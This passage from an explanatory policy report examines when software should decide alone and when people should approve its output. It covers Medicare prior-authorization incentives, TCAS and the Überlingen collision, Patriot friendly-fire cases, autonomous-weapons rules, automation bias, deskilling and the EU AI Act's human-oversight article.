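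The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records. According to EFF, two companies in those records together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to Virtix about patterns of refusal that raised questions, and to three other contractors about problems such as backlogs, but adds that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

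A rule about refusals also leaves out delays. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to respond within three. No clinician had to sign anything during that time, and the patient went without approval as if the request had been refused. Hospitals in Washington told their state association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two. California's law does cover delays, at least when software causes them by judging medical necessity.

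The approve-only rule does provide a safe default when a system fails. Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and planned to approve every request until it was. Mistaken approvals would have cost Medicare money but would not have delayed anyone's treatment.

WISeR's payment rules undermine the clinicians' review. CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from their refusals and takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. EFF found that poor quality scores reduce the payments by only 5% to 10%. For example, if a company earns $100 per refusal, makes 100 refusals of which 40 are wrong, and loses 10 of those 40 on appeal, it earns $8,100 even after the largest reduction. A company that makes only the 60 correct refusals earns $6,000. The real gap may be smaller, because CMS can also withhold payment or end a contract, and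 companies bear the cost of reviewing resubmitted requests.

What a refusal costs the institution differs greatly between these systems:

| System | What software may do alone | Who refuses | What a refusal costs the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop Underwriter | Recommend approval | The lender | An underwriter's time, if the lender reads the application |
| PxDx, as former staff describe it | Approve matching claims | A doctor, in batches | About a second of a doctor's time |
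| WISeR | Approve | A licensed clinician | A clinician's review, but the company earns money from it |
| Robodebt | Claim a debt | The software | Almost nothing, until the refunds |

The approve-only rule protects applicants only if reviewers have to do real work to refuse someone and don't gain from the decision. Most of these institutions could test that cheaply by publishing how often reviewers overrule the software and how long they spend on each refusal. An independent expert could also re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

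Congress may end WISeR before anyone does this. The Senate voted along party lines in July 2026 to keep it, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). A House committee had already backed a bill to cut off its funding. That bill stalled, but the temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on December 11.

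## Which role is accepted in aviation and air defence?

Aviation and air defence both let software act, or require people to obey it, where an error can kill hundreds. Two airliners on a collision course have no safe default, because waiting for someone to decide can be the worse error, whereas a health insurer that runs out of time can approve a request and settle the payment later.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

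Almost every airliner carries TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It uses conventional rule-based software, not machine learning. About once a second it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and their replies include their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and successive distances give the closing speed. The software then estimates

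time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

Two jets flying head-on, each at 250 metres per second, are 48 seconds from meeting when they are 24 kilometres apart. At cruising altitude, the collision-avoidance system TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" at about this point, prompting the crew to look for the other aircraft. With about 35 seconds left, if the jets are also going to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb".

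The units on the two aircraft coordinate over a data link. The first to select a direction transmits it, and the other selects the opposite. Pilots should respond within five seconds and climb or descend at about 1,500 feet a minute. In the remaining 30 seconds that moves each aircraft up to 750 feet, so two that started at the same height pass nearly 1,500 feet apart. If one crew ignores the instruction, the gap is halved, and if the crew does the opposite, there may be no gap.

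Pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even when a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once they report the advisory, the controller stops giving them instructions. TCAS is formally an assistant, because a pilot flies the manoeuvre, but the rules take away the choice that an assistant normally leaves to the expert. In 2009 Airbus went further with an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself, though pilots can disconnect it.

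### The Überlingen collision

The rules were less clear on the night of July 1, 2002, when a Tupolev airliner taking Russian schoolchildren to Spain and a Boeing cargo jet were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two screens alone, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system and the main telephone line. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision.

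Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

Either the controller or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's screen didn't show the TCAS instructions, and TCAS had no information about his.

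German investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the crew's decision to descend against the TCAS advisory. They also found that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an addition. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in January 2001 in much the same way, when one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, but the international rules had not changed. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS. A later version of the software was also better at reversing an instruction when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

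### Software that takes the controls

TCAS still needs a pilot who is conscious and listening. A fighter pilot can black out when a hard turn drains blood from the brain, or can miss the approaching ground while concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, attributes about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16s in 2014, repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency recovery immediately and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot, who can override it. In 2016 it rescued a trainee who had blacked out over Arizona while an instructor shouted at him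 to recover. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

A false alarm could be dangerous too, for example if the software pulled up an aircraft flying low to stay hidden from enemy radar. The designers therefore ranked their goals: do no harm, don't get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. The software acts so late that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. This amounts to a time-based deferral rule, in which the pilot has the final say until almost the last moment when anyone could still save the aircraft.

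### Why regulators can approve these systems

A collision avoidance system has a narrow task with a measurable result. Engineers simulate millions of encounters, based on how fast airliners can climb and on radar recordings of real encounters. They then calculate a risk ratio, which is the chance of a collision with the system divided by the chance without it. If 1,000 simulated encounters end in collision without TCAS and 200 do with it, the ratio is 0.2. The 200 include any collisions the system causes. Engineers can also repeat the simulations with pilots who respond late or not at all.

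Under aviation's strictest standard, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the sampling rule used earlier, showing that directly would take three billion hours without a failure, so simulation alone can't meet the standard. Regulators rely instead on backup systems and on evidence about how engineers built the software, including tests that trace each part of the code to a written requirement.

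That last step is difficult with machine learning, because no engineer writes the individual rules a neural network follows. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed what it calls learning assurance, which includes checking that training data cover the conditions in which a system will operate. It also sorts AI into three levels:

| EASA level | What the AI does | Nearest role in this report |
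|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Supplies information or suggests a decision | Assistant |
| 2, human–AI teaming | Decides and acts while a person oversees it and can override it | Between assistant and autonomous judge |
| 3, advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a person stepping in only when alerted, or with no supervision | Autonomous judge |

"Teaming" doesn't make the AI a partner in this report's sense, because no rule combines separate judgements. EASA's first formal rule proposal on AI, published in November 2025, adapts the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, and leaves Level 3 for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

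Auto GCAS uses conventional software, so these levels don't apply to it, but its function would put it at Level 3. Aviation thus already accepts software that takes the controls. Its caution about AI has more to do with proving how a learned system will behave than with who has the final say.

### Patriot and the supervised machine

Air defence crews face similar time pressure, but an enemy may also be trying to deceive them. The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

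Air defence has a clear need for speed. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi missile because a timing error had built up during 100 hours of continuous running. The missile killed 28 US soldiers.

In the 2003 Iraq war, by contrast, Patriot software misidentified friendly aircraft, which were then shot down. On March 23 a Patriot battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because of the way it was flying. The Tornado didn't answer the signal that should have identified it as friendly. The operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system. The board thought the software would probably have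 reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if they had waited. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado did have the final say. But the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. The war had few of those. The board counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 friendly flights, or more than 4,000 flights per attack. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms during the war, and nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays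 and training to make that possible.

Giving operators more control doesn't help if they misread the situation. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

These cases also show how much the threshold for firing depends on what the object might be if it is not a missile. If a commander counts only deaths, and the object is either a missile that would kill 28 people or a jet carrying two, the rule is to fire when the probability of a missile exceeds 2/(2 + 28), or about 7%. If the alternative is an airliner carrying 290 people, the threshold is 290/(290 + 28), or about 91%. Real decisions are less clear-cut, because most incoming missiles kill nobody and a few more seconds of tracking can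 change the probabilities.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on autonomous weapons is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012. The current version (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and the government calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon.

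Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* what this means in practice. His main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats for a person to track. The software then chooses the targets. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator is on the loop for each shot, but automatic fire cannot begin until someone turns the switch.

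The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. It exempts several categories, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they aim at objects and not people. The distinction between objects and people would not have protected the Tornado, because those who shot it down thought it was a missile.

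All the weapons it covers must work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more operator input. The extra approval process is hard to judge. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had needed to go through it, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

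### Arguments over a legal ban

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. They doubt that software can distinguish fighters from civilians, or weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, as the laws of war require. They also worry about who would answer for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic (2023) called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They also urged the United States to make the Pentagon's reviews transparent and to limit waivers.

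Opponents of a ban reply that software can sometimes strike more accurately than people and with less harm to civilians, as a US government paper argued in 2018. Enemies can also jam the radio link to a remote operator, so a weapon that needs approval for each shot may not work at all. Horowitz objects to the campaigners' standard of "meaningful human control" because many existing guided weapons wouldn't meet it. Once a pilot fires a radar-guided missile, for example, nobody may be able to call it back.

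The two sides disagree partly about which human decision matters. For Horowitz, it is enough that an accountable commander authorises the mission and an operator launches the weapon. Critics want human control closer to the choice of target, since a commander who authorises a search over a wide area can't know exactly what the weapon will find. That concern grows with the time and distance between launch and impact. A missile that searches a patch of empty sky for ten seconds is much less likely to find something unexpected than a drone that hunts over a town for hours.

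There is some common ground on targets. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine reliable autonomous attacks on ships or aircraft than on individual people, whose status as combatants may depend on what they are doing. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that countries prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Such a treaty could allow most missile defence.

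### Where the rules stand in late 2026

A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21 without a commitment to binding rules. Countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

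The US rules may be changing faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the department would limit the risks if the update cut back testing or human judgement.

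In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the military record failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, the only case where US policy already requires a human in the loop. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, and assigns reliability checks to a testing office whose proposed budget the Pentagon has cut by two-thirds.

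Companies have tried to set their own limits. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

The Pentagon has also begun to count waiting as an error. In a memo of November 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The harm that delay can cause normally goes unrecorded. The memo's effect on decisions will depend on whether officials record false alarms, such as those that endanger civilian aircraft, just as carefully.

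### How the two fields differ

Several questions on the checklist for choosing a role give different answers in the two fields:

| | Aviation collision avoidance | Air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About 35 seconds for TCAS, a second or two for Auto GCAS | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Can anyone undo a false alarm? | Usually, by returning to the original course | No, once the missile hits |
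| Testing | Millions of realistic simulated encounters | Exercises and simulations, with few real attacks to compare them with |
| Other side | Cooperates, or is a mountain | Hides, jams and deceives |

Short deadlines favour automation in both fields. Regulators can oblige pilots to obey a TCAS advisory at once because a false one usually causes only an uncomfortable climb, though a sharp manoeuvre can injure passengers. A mistaken Patriot launch kills people, so an operator should use any spare seconds to check, provided the display shows something that could change the decision. There may be no time to check when dozens of missiles arrive together.

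An enemy makes autonomous weapons both more useful and harder to trust. Jamming cuts off the human operator, which is a reason to let the weapon act alone, but the enemy also studies how the weapon chooses targets. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego's warning that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded system into harming friendly forces or local civilians, so that the host country restricts US access to its bases. A hospital or an airline can estimate next year's error rate from last year's cases as long as its equipment and patients don't change, but an air defence unit has to assume that its opponent will look for cases in which the software fails and create more of them.

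## Does requiring a human's approval make decisions safer?

The Patriot operators had the final say when they shot down the British Tornado, killing its two crew members. Lawmakers and companies still treat a person's approval as a safeguard in fields from credit to war. They expect the approver to catch the software's errors, answer for the outcome, consider the individual affected, and give that individual a way to appeal. Approvers can catch errors under the right conditions, but they often do the other three only as a formality.

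### Catching errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals on how officials should oversee software. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

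Green objects that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The clinicians who followed a biased model and the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it are examples. Requiring approval can also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who approves its output, and then blame that official when something goes wrong.

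Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child welfare software is one of the systems in Green's survey. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's hotline workers, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later go into care or be the subject of another report. If the score for going into care was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

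A technical fault made some database searches return zeros, so the software showed wrong scores for some families, though most of these were close to the correct scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

Hotline workers often spotted scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of those with scores that were too low for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the hotline workers' suspicions were often sound. The hotline workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the software wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, they still went ahead 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all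 reports with that mark.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Workers heard the call themselves, and they had the access and time to check the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had learned the job before the software arrived, and they could refuse its recommendation, though this sometimes took a supervisor's signature. The researchers couldn't vary any of these conditions, so their explanation rests on the data and on conversations with county staff. They also don't know whether showing workers the factors behind each score would have helped by exposing the fault or hurt by discouraging them from opening the records.

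However, the errors the workers caught came from the software having wrong facts about a family, and the right facts were within reach. If a model has every fact right but gives too much weight to poverty, for example, checking the records won't reveal the mistake. The workers also don't seem to have realised that the software was broken. They corrected some cases individually while it kept producing wrong scores.

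Green would move the main check from the individual case to the institution. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned and that it improves their decisions. It couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. But such evidence barely exists before launch. Researchers could gather it from Allegheny's workers only because a fault had gone unnoticed in live use and the county was open about it. An agency could get evidence earlier by planting known errors in a trial run.

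### Losing the skill to disagree

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the software already in place would do as well. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

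Something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The study was observational, the patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may just have changed their habits. The Polish team told The Hospitalist that it thinks the change in behaviour is real, because the drop appeared at several centres and among most of the doctors. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous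 ones.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before the software | With it | After giving it up |
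|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it on some patients while still using it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on it, because it didn't help them. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, and the extra practice in between could hide a loss of skill.

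Other findings tend to agree with the Norwegian trial. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software stayed steady, though that study too may not have separated the effect of practice from that of the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it assessed only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

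The Polish result is still a concern for an institution that relies on approval, because its approvers would be using the software every day. Doctors who search less carefully when the software is off may also do so wherever it marks nothing, and only a person could catch what it missed there.

### Who takes the blame

Signing off on a decision makes a person answerable for it, but that protects nobody unless the person could have changed the result. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 US workers about the AI systems they used. The six clinicians made their own decisions and answered for them, while the five bank employees had to explain the software's refusals, often without understanding them. One bank employee described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only apologize.

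The other five worked in or under management systems that allocated shifts, resources or recommendations. They had to justify departing from a system's output but not following it. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers answer for outcomes that software has largely decided. The study can't show how common this is from sixteen interviews.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how, after an accident, the nearest operator can take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

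Elish's example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system had too much water, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in the control room, and inferring it from another tank misled them. Plant managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble started.

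Mock trials show where blame falls when a doctor disagrees with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits over missed abnormalities, including a brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up from March 2026 with 282 people and a similar case. The radiologist missed the bleed in every version:

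| What the mock jurors read | Share who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | |
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI found nothing either | 50% |
| AI found nothing either, and jurors learned how often its "nothing found" is wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| **2026 experiment** | |
| AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once, afterwards | Nearly 75% |
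| AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the flag | 53% |

Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, warns that radiologists now have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients will have extra tests as a result. Under the threshold rule, a radiologist who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should order another scan when the chance of a bleed is above about 5%. If the prospect of a lawsuit makes it three times worse to miss a bleed that AI had flagged, the threshold falls below 2%. The radiologist would then let through many of the false alarms that a human check could have filtered out.

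*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) also found that people judge doctors partly by whether they agree with AI. The 2,808 participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected AI's advice on the chemotherapy dose. When the doctor gave the standard dose, American laypeople rated the choice's reasonableness at 5.45 on a seven-point scale if AI had recommended that dose and 5.03 if it had recommended a different one. The 248 German physicians in the study, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.79, a difference that could be due to chance.

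Patients may also judge an expert by whether the expert asks for the AI's help or the AI checks the work automatically. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had people imagine being the patient in an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. In this experiment and an earlier one on academic advice, errors lowered people's opinion of the expert even when AI had corrected them. In the medical task, people rated the technician as more expert when AI monitored every scan automatically than when the technician asked for its help. Experts who think asking for help looks weak may not ask, which is a reason to run the check every time.

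### A human hearing and an appeal

Green sets out the case for human judgement based on dignity. Software applies fixed rules and can't adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw, and research has found that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair and feel dehumanised by them. But requiring a person's approval addresses this concern only if that person considers the circumstances and can act on them.

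Two of the bank managers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical insurance problems or a natural disaster. The managers thought these facts mattered, but the software gave them little ability to record an exception or change the result. ProPublica reported the opposite problem at Cigna, where doctors could have approved claims but spent about a second on each.

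An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the original decision, so the approver's review can't also count as the appeal. Requiring approval may even weaken the right to appeal, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions. A company that adds a human step can argue that the article's right to contest the result no longer applies. The SCHUFA ruling makes that argument harder to make when the approver nearly always follows the software.

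People also need to know what to contest. The bank employees wanted explanations they could pass on to customers, such as which facts led to a refusal and what change would reverse it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act tries to make effective human oversight a legal requirement. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (over-reliance on the system), interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

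The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the "both flag" rule for panels, and it suits this task because a false alarm can get an innocent person detained.

Suppose the software wrongly matches 100 passers-by, and each of two checkers wrongly confirms 10% of them. If the checkers' errors are independent, one false match gets through. If their errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both are looking at the same blurred picture, five or six get through. The second check is therefore much less useful if the second checker knows the first one's decision. Requiring both to confirm also loses some true matches. If each checker independently confirms 90% of those, both confirm only 81%.

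A false match in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum can deprive someone of their liberty, but EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement in these fields on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law postponed them that summer. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that would check compliance.

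The same law no longer requires organisations to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures to support its development. Training may not protect people much anyway. In a trial included in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. People can thus be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the software's errors its overseers catch.

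### When approval is real

If a reviewer needs six minutes to read a case properly before approving it, they can approve about 80 in an eight-hour day. An institution that sends that reviewer 400 cases a day ensures that most of them will not be read properly.

The approver also needs information that didn't come from the software. Allegheny's workers had the call and the original records, whereas an arbitrator who reads only an AI summary has nothing to compare it with. Approvers who form a view before seeing the output have a judgment of their own to defend, and the 2026 mock trial suggests that this also reduces their legal risk, though it means reading some cases twice.

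Refusing has to be as easy as agreeing, because busy people will agree if only disagreement requires a written reason. An institution can even out the effort by also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals. It should tell approvers the software's error rates and keep a record of those rates, since jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the AI could be wrong.

Approvers need feedback to improve, but they usually get it on only some of their decisions. A visit can show whether a child welfare hotline worker was right to investigate a family, but nobody visits the families whose reports the worker set aside. Someone has to follow up a sample of those reports to find out whether the worker was right to set them aside.

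The last condition is to measure the quality of overrides, because their number says little. Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 300 wrong, and two teams review all of them:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 400 | 150 |
| Software was wrong, so the override fixed an error | 120 | 120 |
| Software was right, so the override created an error | 280 | 30 |
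| Errors left at the end | 460 | 210 |

Team A looks more vigilant, but it leaves more errors than the software would have made alone. Both teams also approved 180 wrong decisions, which a review of overrides would not find. If an independent expert re-examined 500 of either team's approvals at random, about nine errors should turn up. Planting errors among the decisions is a quicker test, as long as someone removes them before they take effect. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that security staff check.

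An institution whose reviewers resemble Team A could allow overrides only from reviewers whose records justify them. If no reviewer's record does, the institution would make fewer errors without the approval step, and could have the reviewers audit samples and hear appeals instead.
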